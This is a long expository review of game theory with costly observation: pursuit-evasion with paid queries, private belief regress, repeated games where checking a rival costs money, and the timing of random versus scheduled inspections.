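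SHADOW won 310 of the 500 test chases, slightly more than the 288 won by the best fixed timetable, the 40-step one. The paper reports this lead as statistically significant (p = 0.013), but a simple comparison of the win counts gives a p-value of about 0.16. SHADOW's advantage over the other learning programs is much clearer.

SHADOW queries at irregular intervals. It queries in 17.2% of steps on average, which would be about one query every 6 steps in a single long chase. But the average gap between its queries is 29 steps, so its behaviour must differ widely between chases. In the sample chases, the pursuer usually searches near its starting point first, queries if that fails, and then circles the evader's estimated position. In one chase, it queries several times in quick succession and corners the evader.

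The program's estimate of its own uncertainty tends to rise during the 20 steps before it looks. In the linear-quadratic games, uncertainty depends only on the time since the last look. Here, the program's estimate helps predict the size of the error even after accounting for that time.

### What the learned strategies depend on

La Gatta and colleagues tested how much the prediction component matters by removing it from one or both players. The pursuer won 62.0% of chases when both had it, 65.8% when only the pursuer did, 47.2% when neither did and 17.0% when only the evader did. The pursuer also queried less often with prediction, in 15% of steps when only it had the component compared with 24% when neither player did.

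Memory also affects who wins. When neither player had memory, the pursuer won 11.2% of chases and was shot in the other 88.8%. When only the pursuer had memory, it won 60.4% according to the appendix but 88.8% according to the main text. The main text's figure is probably a mistake, since it matches the share of pursuers shot when neither player had memory.

SHADOW won less often and queried less often when the shooting radius was larger, and it made its last query from farther away. The radius explained only about 3% of the variation in query frequency, however. The two other learning programs tested this way showed no significant response to the radius. The evader's relative speed had no significant effect on how often any of the three won.

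SHADOW's training suggests that the timing of queries matters as well as their frequency. During the first 7,500 chases, the pursuer learned to query less and was shot less often. The evader then improved, and the pursuer often ran out of time. After about 14,500 chases, the pursuer's win rate settled above 60%. The share of steps with a query hardly changed during the pursuer's last improvement, but the average gap between queries settled at about 30 steps.

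Stable training results do not show that the strategies form an equilibrium. The paper defines a Nash equilibrium for the game but does not test whether either player could gain by deviating. One test would be to freeze the trained pursuer and train a new evader against it, then do the reverse. If either new player did substantially better than the one it replaced, the original pair would not be an equilibrium.

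This also matters for the paper's estimate of what information is worth. La Gatta and colleagues define a critical cost, the highest fee per query at which some equilibrium still gives the pursuer a payoff of at least zero. They estimate a lower limit for this cost by dividing the pursuer's average payoff without fees by its average number of queries, which gives 42.3 for SHADOW when both players have the prediction component. But their proof that this is a lower limit requires the game to be zero-sum and the strategies to be in equilibrium. The game in the experiments is not zero-sum, and nobody has shown that the strategies are in equilibrium.

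The figure is an average over all queries and includes what the pursuer could earn without making any, so it also doesn't measure how much one more query would help. A program that rarely queries can therefore get a high figure even if it plays badly. P-DQN and MultiHead PPO both have higher figures than SHADOW, although they win far less often.

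## What changes when each player buys information privately?

The tug captains share a link, and a radar pulse in Huang and Zhu's chase shows both players the same gap, so each player in these games knows exactly what the other believes. If players keep their readings private, each has to estimate the state, the other player's estimate of the state, the other player's estimate of that first estimate, and so on without end.

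### Estimates of estimates

One move of a chase along a line is enough to show how this works. Let x be the evader's position relative to the pursuer, which may be positive or negative. The pursuer moves by p and the evader by e, and the pursuer then pays the evader

(x − p + e)² + p² − 10e²

Before taking any readings, both players expect x to be 0. Each then gets a private reading of x whose noise has the same variance as x. Each player's best estimate of x is therefore half its own reading.

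The pursuer's best move is half the value it expects for x + e, and the evader's is a ninth of the value it expects for x − p. Each player therefore needs to forecast the other's move, which depends on a reading it hasn't seen.

Suppose the pursuer's reading is 8, so its estimate of x is 4. The evader's reading is x plus independent noise, so the pursuer expects that reading to be 4 and the evader's estimate to be 2. By the same reasoning, the pursuer expects the evader to think that the pursuer's estimate is 1.

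A pursuer that ignored the evader would move by half of its estimate of 4, or 2. An evader that expects this thinks the pursuer's estimate is half of its own, so it expects the pursuer to cover a quarter of the distance. It moves by a ninth of the remaining three quarters, which is a twelfth of its own estimate. The pursuer thinks the evader's estimate is 2, so it expects the evader to move by 0.167, and it moves by 2.083 instead of 2. If the evader allows for this change and the pursuer responds again, the pursuer's move becomes 2.082. Further rounds leave it the same to three decimal places.

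The regress causes no difficulty here because each estimate of an estimate is a fixed fraction of the one before, so a player can calculate the whole series from its own reading. This is no longer true with a second move. The pursuer knows how far it moved but not how far the evader moved, because that depended on the evader's private reading. The evader's estimate now reflects things that the pursuer's own estimate doesn't capture, so the pursuer has to track it separately, and likewise each further layer of estimates.

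Steering and looking can also no longer be treated as separate problems. The captain holding a ship over a wreck knew every engine order, so no order could make the estimate of the ship's position worse. Here the pursuer can't see all of the evader's moves, and the unseen ones add to the pursuer's error, so the evader has a reason to move in ways that mislead the pursuer.

*Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) traces work on games with partial and asymmetric information back to the 1960s. Early researchers recognised that an equilibrium strategy might have to use a player's entire history of readings. They made most progress with games in which one player sees everything or sees nothing after the start. In one of their 2016 papers, Maity and Baras required both players to observe at the same times,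 because observing at different times would have led to the problem of strategies that might need the entire history.

### What secrecy adds to a purchase

Now suppose the evader sees x for free, while the pursuer can see it only by paying for an exact look. The variance of x is 100. A pursuer that doesn't look has no reason to move in either direction, so it stays where it is.

The evader's best move depends on whether it thinks the pursuer has observed x. It widens the gap by a ninth if it thinks the pursuer has not, but by only a nineteenth if it thinks the pursuer has, because the pursuer will then undo much of the effort.

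If the purchase is overt, the evader always gets this right. A look then lowers the pursuer's expected cost from 111.1 to 52.6, so it is worth 58.5. If the purchase is covert, the pursuer can do something the evader doesn't expect:

- If the evader expects no look, a secret look is worth 61.7, because the evader runs too hard against a pursuer that can see it.
- If the evader expects a look, secretly skipping it costs the pursuer only 55.4, because the evader holds back for no reason.

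For fees between 55.4 and 61.7, the pursuer therefore wants to do the opposite of what the evader expects. The only equilibrium in this range is mixed.

| Fee | Overt purchase | Covert purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Always looks | Always looks |
| 58 | Always looks | Looks 57% of the time |
| 60 | Never looks | Looks 26% of the time |
| 65 | Never looks | Never looks |

Secrecy lowers this pursuer's cost by less than 1%, because the evader's effort cost is so high that its beliefs hardly affect how far it runs. If the evader's effort cost were only twice the pursuer's, a mixed equilibrium would exist for fees from 88.9 to 200, and secrecy would lower the pursuer's cost by up to 7%. In a game with many moves, the evader could also keep acting on a mistaken belief for a long time.

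An overt purchase reveals that the buyer now knows more, and it can reveal what the buyer knew before. Suppose the pursuer has a lookout who can usually hear the evader's engine, and the pursuer switches on its radar only when the lookout loses the sound. An evader that detects a pulse learns that the pursuer had lost track of it. If it detects nothing for a while, it can infer that the lookout still hears the engine. The pursuer may therefore want to buy some sweeps it doesn't need, or skip some it does need, so that the evader learns less from its radar.

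### Private looks on a fixed timetable

In 1977, Olsder studied a game in which the players look independently and privately, and solved a two-stage version as a matrix game, a table with one player's options as rows and the other's as columns. This approach is hard to extend to longer games because each extra chance to look doubles the number of possible timetables for looking. Bernhard and Pourtallier studied pursuit with costly information in 1994.

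In a 2016 paper, Maity and Baras analysed a continuous-time chase that is zero-sum apart from the fees. Each player can buy an exact observation at any time, at its own fee. Neither player learns when the other observes or what it sees.

Maity and Baras needed two simplifications to solve this game. To predict the state between observations, each player must guess the other's control, which depends on the other's estimate of the state. That estimate depends in turn on the other's guess about the first player, and so on. Maity and Baras have each player assume that the other's latest information is as old as its own. Each player then keeps only two estimates, its own and a stand-in for the opponent's, which ends the regress.

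The other simplification, mentioned in the last section, is that each player guards against an opponent that sees everything, so only its own errors matter. The size of those errors depends on the noise and the time since the player's last look, so each player can compute its whole timetable before the game starts.

For the long chase along a line in the last section, with a fee of 2 for each player, these formulas give the following intervals between looks. (The figures are not in the paper.)

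| Price of the evader's effort | Shared looks: pursuer | Shared looks: evader | Private looks: pursuer | Private looks: evader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Never | 1.90 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | Never | 1.41 | 2 |
| 1.25 | 2 | Never | 0.89 | 1 |

A private look, unlike a shared one, helps only the player who buys it, so the evader now buys looks too. If the players are equally manoeuvrable and pay the same fee, they look equally often.

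These timetables are cautious plans and may not form an equilibrium. In the first row of the table, the pursuer prepares for an evader that sees everything, but the evader looks only once every 6 units of time. In equilibrium, the pursuer would plan for the evader's actual timetable. Maity and Baras say that the estimates might evolve differently if a player knew something about the other's information, and they leave that case for later work.

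They also conclude that without noise, neither player needs to look after the start. This is true as long as both players keep to their plans, but a player who expects the other never to look may have a reason to deviate.

### When one player sees everything

Maity (2023), in *Efficient Communication for Pursuit-Evasion Games with Asymmetric Information*, analysed a game without noise in which the pursuer still needs to look. The evader always sees the state and knows when the pursuer has looked. The pursuer relies on a fixed sensor, such as a ground radar, that sends it the exact state on request. Requests are free, but the pursuer can make only a limited number and wants to make as few as possible.

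The regress isn't a problem here because the evader knows everything the pursuer knows, so it can work out the pursuer's estimate exactly. The pursuer can also predict the evader's position exactly, as long as the evader stays on the expected course.

In Maity's example, the evader starts 1 unit ahead of the pursuer and the game lasts 1 unit of time. The pursuer tries to minimize a score equal to a quarter of its own squared speed minus half of the evader's squared speed, both integrated over the game, plus the squared final distance. If both players see everything, the pursuer chases at a speed of 4/3 and the evader flees at 2/3. The final distance and the pursuer's score are both 1/3.

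Suppose the pursuer commits to a speed of 4/3 and never looks. If the evader moves at 2/3 + w instead of 2/3 for the whole game, the final distance changes by w. The evader gains w² from the distance and loses w²/2 from its effort, for a net gain of w²/2, so 2/3 is the worst constant speed it could choose. If the evader stood still, the pursuer's cost would rise from 1/3 to 5/9. The evader would gain even more by doubling back past the pursuer, and this gain would increase with its speed.

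A single update is enough to prevent this. If the evader changes its speed by w for only the last L units of time, it gains w²L² from distance and loses w²L/2 from effort. The change benefits the evader only if L is more than 1/2, so the update must come no earlier than time 0.5, halfway through the game. A similar calculation for the period before the update shows that the update must come before time 0.75. With one update between those times, the pursuer does as well as if it could see the evader continuously. The evader has no reason to leave its course, so the pursuer learns nothing new from the update.

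In a noisy chase, the pursuer pays to look so that it can correct its estimate. In this example, which has no noise, looking is useful only because it would expose a change of course. The conclusion that players never need to look when there is no noise is wrong because the evader can gain by changing its speed without seeing the pursuer, as long as it is confident that the pursuer won't look.

Maity proved that for any set of update times, the pursuer either does as well as with continuous sight or can lose an unlimited amount. To find the smallest number of updates, the pursuer starts at the end of the game and works backwards, making each interval as long as it can be without giving the evader a reason to deviate. The update times usually have some slack, which Maity suggests using to allow for transmission delays.

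The loss is unlimited only because the evader's effort is unlimited, as in Huang and Zhu's chase. A pursuer facing a real evader might prefer to skip an update and accept a somewhat worse result, but the model does not allow this.

The evader also faces a dilemma because it doesn't know when the next update will come. It wastes effort if it leaves its course and the pursuer then gets an update, but it misses an opportunity if it stays on course and no update comes. The dilemma disappears if the sensor watches the evader continuously and decides when to transmit. The evader then knows that the sensor will report any deviation in time, and the pursuer can take silence to mean that its estimate is still good enough.

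### What the 2026 methods can compute

If both players have noisy private readings, neither can work out the other's estimate exactly. Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information*, compute the regress of estimates about each other's estimates one layer at a time. In their example, one spacecraft pursues another in low orbit from 100 metres behind. Each gets a noisy reading of their relative position ten times a second, and neither sees the other's thrust. The state has two components for relative position and two for relative velocity.

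The calculation starts with an evader that does nothing, which leaves the pursuer with an ordinary one-player problem and an average cost of 97.40. To find its best reply, the evader has to track both the state and the pursuer's estimate of it, which takes eight numbers. The pursuer then tracks twelve numbers to reply to the evader, and the two continue to alternate. By the eighth round, the evader is tracking 64 numbers.

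The cost settles at 104.52 after 11 rounds. If the penalty on the evader's effort is lowered almost to the point where the evader could make the system unstable, the calculation takes 40 rounds, but the cost rises only to 105.24. Guan and colleagues explain that the higher layers of belief matter little because the players can barely observe or influence them. They found the same pattern in 1,000 randomly generated stable systems. But they haven't proved that the calculation always settles, and they consider only strategies that are linear in the estimates.

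In the forward-backward paper, Guan and colleagues avoid the regress by having each player assume that the other's estimate is the same as its own. Each player then tracks only as many numbers as the state has. They report that this shortcut gives a total cost within 1% of that from the full calculation when the two sensors are about equally good, and within 10% when they are very different.

These percentages make the shortcut look better than it is, because most of the cost would be there even if the evader did nothing. The table below shows how much the evader adds to that baseline in each of the three test cases.

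| Sensors | Added by the evader, full calculation | Added by the evader, shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| Pursuer's nearly exact, evader's nearly useless | 0.0% | 9.2% |
| Pursuer's nearly useless, evader's nearly exact | 4.3% | 0.1% |

The shortcut works well when the sensors are alike. When they differ, it predicts an effect from a nearly blind evader that has none, and it misses almost all of the effect of an evader that sees well. This is a serious limitation for games with costly private observations, because a player who has just paid for an observation knows much more than one who hasn't.

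In both methods, readings are free and arrive on schedule, so players never choose whether to buy one. Each player also knows how accurate the other's sensor is, which they would no longer know if purchases were secret. In their paper on best responses, Guan and colleagues note that a player unsure about one feature of the game, such as whether the other player could jam its sensor, would need a separate set of nested beliefs for each possibility. After ten chances to look in secret, there are 1,024 possible records of when a player looked.

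Qiu, Fotiadis and colleagues came closer to making observation a choice in *Multi-Robot Coordination via Stochastic Dynamic Games with Strategic Decentralized Sparse Estimation* (2026). They consider teams such as NASA's CADRE rovers, which are meant to map the Moon's surface with limited energy. Each robot has its own objective and noisy readings, and the robots can't exchange data while they work. As in the forward-backward method, each robot assumes the others share its estimate.

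Qiu and colleagues first compute steering rules for robots that use all their sensors. They then keep those rules fixed and use a tuned penalty to remove the readings that matter least. The penalty is lower for readings of robots whose positions strongly affect how the observing robot steers. In the best case they report, the robots use 79.2% fewer groups of readings, and their average cost, not counting sensing, rises by 4.2%. If every group of readings costs the same, this is worthwhile when the full set would cost more than about 5.3% of the original average cost.

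That is useful to someone designing the whole team, but it doesn't show what the robots would choose for themselves. The penalty is a setting in the algorithm rather than a price each robot pays, and the robots don't adjust their steering after they lose sensors. All the robots also know in advance which readings each will use. If robots could buy readings privately, one might save money by dropping a reading the others expect it to use, or gain by secretly buying one they think it lacks. Qiu and colleagues don't test either possibility.

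## Can cooperation survive when checking on the other player costs money?

The follower bakery paid to see the move its rival had just made, but the two played only once. Firms that compete every day can also respond tomorrow to what they learn today, and the prospect of that response may make both keep an agreement. In these repeated games, a player pays to see the other player's past action instead of a drifting position.

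Suppose two petrol stations, A and B, at opposite ends of a town have agreed to charge a high price. Every day, each station either keeps to the agreement (C, for cooperate) or cuts its price (D, for defect). The table gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B plays C | B plays D |
|---|---|---|
| A plays C | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A plays D | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each station earns 1 more by cutting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither cuts than if both do. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. If the stations play it once, the only equilibrium is for both to cut.

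### When checking is free

The *discount factor* δ is the weight a player gives to tomorrow's payoff relative to today's, so patient players have a δ close to 1. Suppose both stations play *grim trigger*, which means they cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. A station that cooperates earns 1 every day, which is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. A station that cuts earns 2 today and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/2.

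The *folk theorem* generalises this. If players are patient enough and see each other's actions for free, an equilibrium can produce almost any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee on its own. As *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) explains for the prisoner's dilemma, the players can reach these payoffs by rotating among pairs of actions in the right proportions. For example, if A is allowed to cut its price every fourth day while B always cooperates, A averages 1.25 and B averages 0.5. B accepts this because the alternative is a permanent price war.

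### Why trigger strategies fail when checks cost money

Now suppose a station can't infer the other's price from its own takings and has to send somebody across town to read it. Suppose also that the other station can't tell whether it did. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi showed in *Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (2003) that grim trigger then fails, however little checking costs.

Under grim trigger, each station is certain that the other charged the high price today, so neither pays to check, just as the follower bakery didn't pay when it was sure of the leader's batch. Either station could then cut its price unseen and earn 1 more every day. Miyagawa and colleagues point out that in any equilibrium without randomisation, the players never check and play an equilibrium of the one-period game in every period. The stations would therefore cut their prices every day.

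This argument depends on the checks being secret. If each station could see whether the other had checked, they could punish a missed check as harshly as a price cut. With a fee of 0.1, both would then check every day and earn 0.9.

### How often the partner has to cheat

If checks are secret, a station will pay for one only if it might find something that changes what it does next. Suppose discovering a price cut is worth 2 to the station that checks, and a check costs 0.1. If the other station cuts its price with probability p, a check is worth 2p on average, so checking is worthwhile only if p is at least 5%. The other station must therefore cut its price now and then for the checks to continue. It is willing to do so only if the expected punishment exactly offsets its gain from a cut.

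This repair doesn't work with only the two actions in the table, because a station gains nothing by finding out about a cut. A station that randomises between C and D must find D as good as C today, and D is also its best action in a price war. It could therefore cut every day, never check, and do as well as under any other plan.

Miyagawa and colleagues get around this by adding a third action, E. If both players choose E, each gets 0. In the version used here, each gets −2 if only one of them chooses it (the original has −1). Both playing E is an equilibrium of the one-period game, and it gives the stations a punishment in which C and D are both mistakes. They can then use the following strategies:

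- On a normal day, each station plays C 95% of the time and D 5% of the time, and both check.
- If exactly one of them played D, both play E for a day or two without checking, then return to normal.
- If either plays E on a normal day, both play E forever.

A station that skips a check and misses a cut plays C against E the next day and loses 2. Since this happens 5% of the time, the check is worth its fee of 0.1. (The station would also waste a check the next day, which makes up for the discounting.) With a discount factor of 0.99, the punishment has to last 1.5 days on average to cancel the gain from a cut, so the stations use a public lottery to choose between one day and two.

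On normal days each station averages 0.95, or 0.85 after the fee. About one normal day in ten leads to a punishment, which lowers the long-run average to 0.74. The next table gives the same calculation for other fees, assuming very patient stations. (The worked examples here and below use the papers' models, but the figures do not appear in the papers.)

| Fee per check | How often each station cheats | Average payoff |
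|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 0.19 |

With a small fee, the stations stay close to full cooperation, but above a fee of about 0.36 they would do better to abandon the agreement. A higher fee hurts them because they pay more for each check and must also cheat more often to make checking worthwhile.

The 2003 result therefore holds only for small fees. It also requires a one-period equilibrium that can serve as a punishment, and neither the cooperative action nor the occasional cheat can be a best reply to that punishment. Many games with more than two actions meet these conditions. Suppose two partners split their output equally, and each unit of effort produces one unit of output and costs the partner who makes it 0.75. The folk theorem then holds for small fees if the partners can vary their effort in steps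 of a quarter or finer. A partner can cheat by doing three quarters of the work, and the other can distinguish this from the punishment, which is doing none.

### Cooperation at any fee

Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2008), in *The folk theorem for repeated games with observation costs*, proved that sufficiently patient players can cooperate whatever the fee for checking. This holds even if a check costs 5, more than twice what a station can earn in a day. A discovery worth 2 would not cover that fee, even if the partner cheated every day.

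The solution is to check rarely and make each check worth more. A fee of 5 paid one day in 100 costs an average of only 0.05 per day. And if finding out about a cut is worth 500 instead of 2, the partner has to cheat only 1% of the time for a check to be worth its fee.

Their 2004 working paper of the same title sets out the model. Each day, the stations first choose their prices. Each then sees its own sales, a free but noisy signal of what the other charged. A public lottery, such as the last digit of a stock index, then determines whether today is a check day. Finally, each station secretly decides whether to pay to see the other's price. Because the lottery comes last before this decision, neither station knows when it sets its price whether the other will check it.

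The theorem assumes that every free signal can occur whatever the players do, and that each player's action has some effect, however weak, on at least one other player's free signal. It also requires the usual condition that the players' payoffs can vary independently of one another.

The equilibrium moves between three kinds of period:

1. **Cooperation.** Each station usually keeps its price high but has a small chance of cutting it. On most days the lottery calls no check and they carry on. After a check day, a lottery picks one of the stations, and if that station cut its price, a permanent price war may follow. The chance of this is just high enough to make a cut no better than cooperation. With one check day in 100 and a discount factor of 0.999, it is about 20%.
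2. **Examination.** If no price war starts, the lottery picks a station to prove that it checked. Suppose it picks A. A has to state whether B cut its price, and does so with its own price today: one price means yes and another means no. If A skipped the check, it may give the wrong answer.
3. **Report.** B already knows the right answer, so it won't pay to see A's. Instead, it looks at its own sales, which give a rough idea of what A charged. It then uses its next price to approve or disapprove of A's answer. It follows its sales signal only 90% of the time, so A can't be sure of the verdict without paying to see it.

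A gets slightly better terms in the next run of cooperation if B approves, and slightly worse terms if not. The terms set how often the stations use each pair of actions in their rotation, as when A was allowed a cut every fourth day. They also offset what each station gained or lost during the examination and report, so B gains nothing by giving a false verdict.

The rewards for A can be large because a run of cooperation lasts a long time. A change of 0.1 per day adds up to 100 over 1,000 days. Making check days rarer therefore lowers the average cost of checking and raises the amount at stake in each check, so cooperation can survive however high the fee is.

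This generality requires very patient players. Suppose the fee is 1, each station cheats 5% of the time, sales point to the right answer 60% of the time, and the terms can change by 0.1 per day. The working paper's formulas then imply that the rewards and penalties justify a check only if check days come less than about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. Such rare checks would deter cuts only if the stations discounted the future by no more than about 1% per year. Miyagawa and colleagues designed the construction to cover as many games as possible, and a scheme made for one particular game might need much less patience. Still, the theorem is not a prediction that real firms will cooperate when checks are expensive.

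### With and without conversation

The examination replaces communication between the players, which would make the problem easier. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2003), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, had already proved a folk theorem for any fee in a model where players can make public announcements. The players randomise their actions and tell each other what they saw, and a player who didn't check can't reliably give the right report. This version of the theorem needs no free signals.

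Miyagawa and colleagues showed that firms in their model could keep prices high by communicating through their prices instead of talking. They note that this matters for antitrust law, which relies on evidence of explicit communication.

Players can also afford a high fee if each check reveals more. In a model by Flesch and Perea, players can buy information about past periods as well as the current one. Lehrer and Solan (2018), in *High frequency repeated games with costly monitoring*, report that the folk theorem holds in this model with three or more players if each has at least four actions, and with four or more players if each has at least three.

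None of this covers the plain two-action dilemma without announcements, free signals or records. Hino (2018), in *A folk theorem in infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with small observation cost*, solved that case by having players randomise their checks instead of their actions. After an initial period in which its price may be high or low, a cooperating station always keeps its price high but occasionally skips a check. If it skips one, it cuts its price from the next day on. The other station can't see the skipped check, so it can never be sure that cooperation will continue and has to keep checking to find out.

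This avoids the earlier problem with two actions. A station strictly prefers to cooperate if it has just seen the other cooperate, and prefers to cut if it has seen a cut, so the information has value.

Hino assumes that a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than by defecting against a defector. Both gains are 1 in the petrol stations' table, but the assumption holds if a station that cooperates alone loses only 0.5. With that change, a discount factor of 0.52 and a fee of 0.002, each station cooperates on the first day with a probability of 97% and later skips about 2.3% of its checks. Each station's average payoff is 0.93.

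More patient stations would have to skip more checks, and cooperation would end sooner. Hino therefore has them split the days among separate games, a method from earlier work by Ellison. With a discount factor of 0.99, they would rotate through 65 games, playing each one every 65 days, and the next round of each game would count for about 0.52 as much as the current one. Cooperation in each game ends for good after an average of about 22 rounds. That is nearly four years away, so the eventual loss matters little to the stations today.

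Hino's theorem covers only very small fees. To guarantee 90% of the cooperative payoff in this example, the proof requires a fee of less than a trillionth, although the strategy itself still works at a fee of 0.002.

| Result | Fee | What the players need |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Porath and Kahneman | Any | Public announcements |
| Miyagawa and colleagues, 2003 | Small | A suitable punishment, usually a third action, and a public lottery |
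| Miyagawa and colleagues, 2008 | Any | Weak free signals and a lottery between acting and checking |
| Hino | Small | Nothing more for equal payoffs near full cooperation; a lottery between acting and checking for the full folk theorem |

### When a check costs more than a period is worth

In the folk theorems, the fee stays fixed relative to one period's payoff as the players become more patient. But players may count as patient because they interact often. If the stations reset their prices every hour instead of every day, each period is worth less, while a trip across town costs the same. Lehrer and Solan study this case. Their examples include tax audits and inspections under arms treaties, which take the same effort however short the period they cover. In their model, the fee is small compared with the whole relationship but large compared with a single period. Checks are overt, and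 both players know what each check found.

Suppose permanent cooperation is worth a total of 1 to each station and a check costs 0.01. If a single period accounts for less than 0.5% of that total, cooperation fails, and neither station can earn more than the 0 it gets from a permanent price war.

To see why, take the equilibrium that is best for A, and suppose that A might check in the first period. A must then earn as much when it checks as it does in the equilibrium overall. The most it can earn in that period is 2 × 0.5% = 0.01, which doesn't cover the fee. A would therefore have to earn more in the rest of the game than in its best equilibrium, which is impossible because play in the rest of the game is itself an equilibrium. So A doesn't check in the first period. B can then cut its price safely, and A earns at most 0 in that period. Since A can't do better later than in its best equilibrium,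 its payoff in that equilibrium is at most 0.

In other games, some cooperation survives. Lehrer and Solan show that a player's average payoff can't exceed the most it could get in one period while its opponent plays a best reply. If the player randomises, this limit is based on its worst payoff among the actions it uses. They describe a game with three actions per player in which the only one-period equilibrium gives each player 1, but this limit is at least 2. If both players' limits exceed what they can guarantee on their own, equilibria can come close to any feasible payoffs within those limits, provided the fee is small and the periods are much shorter still.

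The same limit applies to a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents that each play only once. In Lehrer and Solan's model, both players care about the future, but a player who isn't being checked acts as if only the current round mattered.

### Which assumption makes the difference?

Lehrer and Solan attribute the contrast with the folk theorems to the size of the fee relative to one period's payoff. They add that it is crucial that both players know when a check has taken place. This explanation is not quite complete, because their argument rules out cooperation between the petrol stations whenever a check costs more than 2 days of mutual cooperation, however patient the stations are, while the theorem of Miyagawa and colleagues allows a fee of 5 or 500.

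Cooperation can survive if a lottery is added between acting and checking. The checks are still overt and cost 0.01, as in Lehrer and Solan's model, and each period is worth 0.1% of the total. After the stations set their prices, a public lottery requires both to check with probability 0.11%. If either refuses or is found to have cut its price, both cut prices forever. Cutting the price gains a station 0.001 but carries a 0.11% chance of losing a future worth 0.99. Refusing to check saves 0.01 but loses that same future. Neither is worthwhile, so the stations always cooperate and earn 0.989 each. With shorter periods, they could reduce the chance of a check in proportion and earn just as much.

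Without the lottery, A decides when to check, so A has to recover the fee during the rest of the game. The lottery makes this repayment unnecessary because refusing to check would end the agreement.

Lehrer and Solan's negative result therefore holds only when the fee exceeds what a player could gain in one period, both players know at once when either has checked, and no public signal calls for a check after they have acted. With a fee of 0.1 per day, the stations could check every day. If checks are secret, B doesn't know that A has paid for one, so A may expect a higher payoff after checking than any equilibrium known to both players would give it. Ben-Porath and Kahneman's players choose their actions and checks at the same time, with no lottery in between, but can still cooperate at any fee because their checks are secret. Their announcements alone would not be enough, since Lehrer and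 Solan find that free conversation makes no difference in their own two-player model.

### Scarce information instead of expensive information

Several later papers limit what players can learn instead of charging for it. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) let patience and the precision of monitoring vary together and derive a limit on how strong players' incentives can be. As in Lehrer and Solan's model, patience alone is not enough for cooperation, because the information available in each period may shrink as players become more patient.

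Large groups face a similar limit. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, consider N players with discount factor δ who receive an amount of information K about one another each period. If (1 − δ)N/K grows without bound, the players can do little better than if they ignored the future. If (1 − δ)N log(N)/K shrinks to zero, a folk theorem holds, and random audits that are equally likely to select each player are enough to support it. In a cooperative of 1,000 farms that can audit one farm per period, each farm is audited on average once every 1,000 periods, so the farms have to care about payoffs at least that far ahead.

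In *The folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with endogenous private monitoring* (Carmona and Laohakunakorn, 2023), the players choose in each period what each of them will be able to see, and a fixed rule settles any disagreement. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), monitoring is imperfect, and players apply a statistical test to the evidence before they punish anyone. Waiting for enough evidence gives a cheat time to profit, so patience matters here even though nobody pays to observe.

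## Should observation times be predictable?

The harbour office tracks its drifting buoy best by taking a satellite fix every four periods, and it could publish that timetable. The petrol stations used a lottery to decide when to check each other's prices, so neither station knew whether the other would check when it set its own price. Researchers who study tracking usually recommend regular observations, while many who study inspection recommend random ones. Both can be right, because a fix improves an estimate, while an inspection gives people a reason to behave well even if it finds nothing.

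Randomizing observation times only makes tracking worse. Suppose the harbour office bought a fix with probability 1/4 in every period. It would spend as much on fees as before, but its average error variance would double, from 1.5 to 3, because the long gaps add more error than the short ones save. Even with the best probability, about 35%, its total cost would be 4.66 per period instead of 3.5.

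### The lowest rate that deters shirking

Suppose a restaurant saves 50 a day by not cleaning its kitchen, and pays a fine of 10,000 if an inspector finds the kitchen dirty. The inspector sees only the kitchen's current condition, and the owner can clean it in an hour. If the owner knows the date of the next inspection, they leave the kitchen dirty until just before then and never pay a fine.

Now suppose inspections come at a constant random rate m. The chance of one in the next short interval dt is then m × dt, however long ago the last one was. An owner who skips the cleaning during that interval gains g × dt, where g is the saving per unit of time, and expects to lose m × dt × P, where P is the fine. Cleaning is at least as good as skipping if

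m ≥ g / P

Here the lowest rate that keeps the owner cleaning is 50/10,000 = 0.005 per day, or one inspection every 200 days on average. The rate should also be constant, because raising it above 0.005 in one month deters nothing extra, and the owner stops cleaning if it falls below 0.005 in another.

Known dates work much better if a lapse leaves a lasting trace. Suppose grease builds up in the ducts, where the owner can't remove it, so an inspection reveals any lapse since the last one. An owner who skips the cleaning for a whole interval T gains gT and then certainly pays P, so it is enough to inspect every P/g days, which is again 200 days. Random inspections have no advantage here, although they were essential when the owner could clean up in an hour.

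### When the inspector also wants information

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, studied a regulator who inspects for both reasons. A firm's quality is high or low. Shocks arrive at rate λ, and each one redraws the quality, which is more likely to be high if the firm is making more effort. The public learns the quality only when the regulator pays for an inspection and publishes the result. There are no fines. The firm earns revenue in proportion to its reputation, which is the public's belief that its quality is high, and pays k per unit of effort.

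Effort today is useful to the firm only if it produces high quality that lasts until the next inspection. If that inspection is a time τ away, the firm values the reward at e^(−(r+λ)τ) of its full amount, where r is the discount rate and λ allows for shocks in the meantime. Varas and colleagues proved that full effort is an equilibrium if and only if, at every moment,

expected value of e^(−(r+λ)τ) ≥ q, where q = k(r+λ)/λ

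With r = 0.1 and λ = 1 per year, and k = 0.5, q is 0.55. If the firm knows the inspection dates, its incentive is weakest just after an inspection, and the gap between inspections can be at most 0.54 years. If inspections come at a constant random rate, the lowest sufficient rate is (r+λ)q/(1−q) = 1.34 per year, or an average of one every 0.74 years. Random timing therefore requires over a quarter fewer inspections. With known dates, the incentive rises above what is needed as each date approaches, and the excess does not benefit the regulator.

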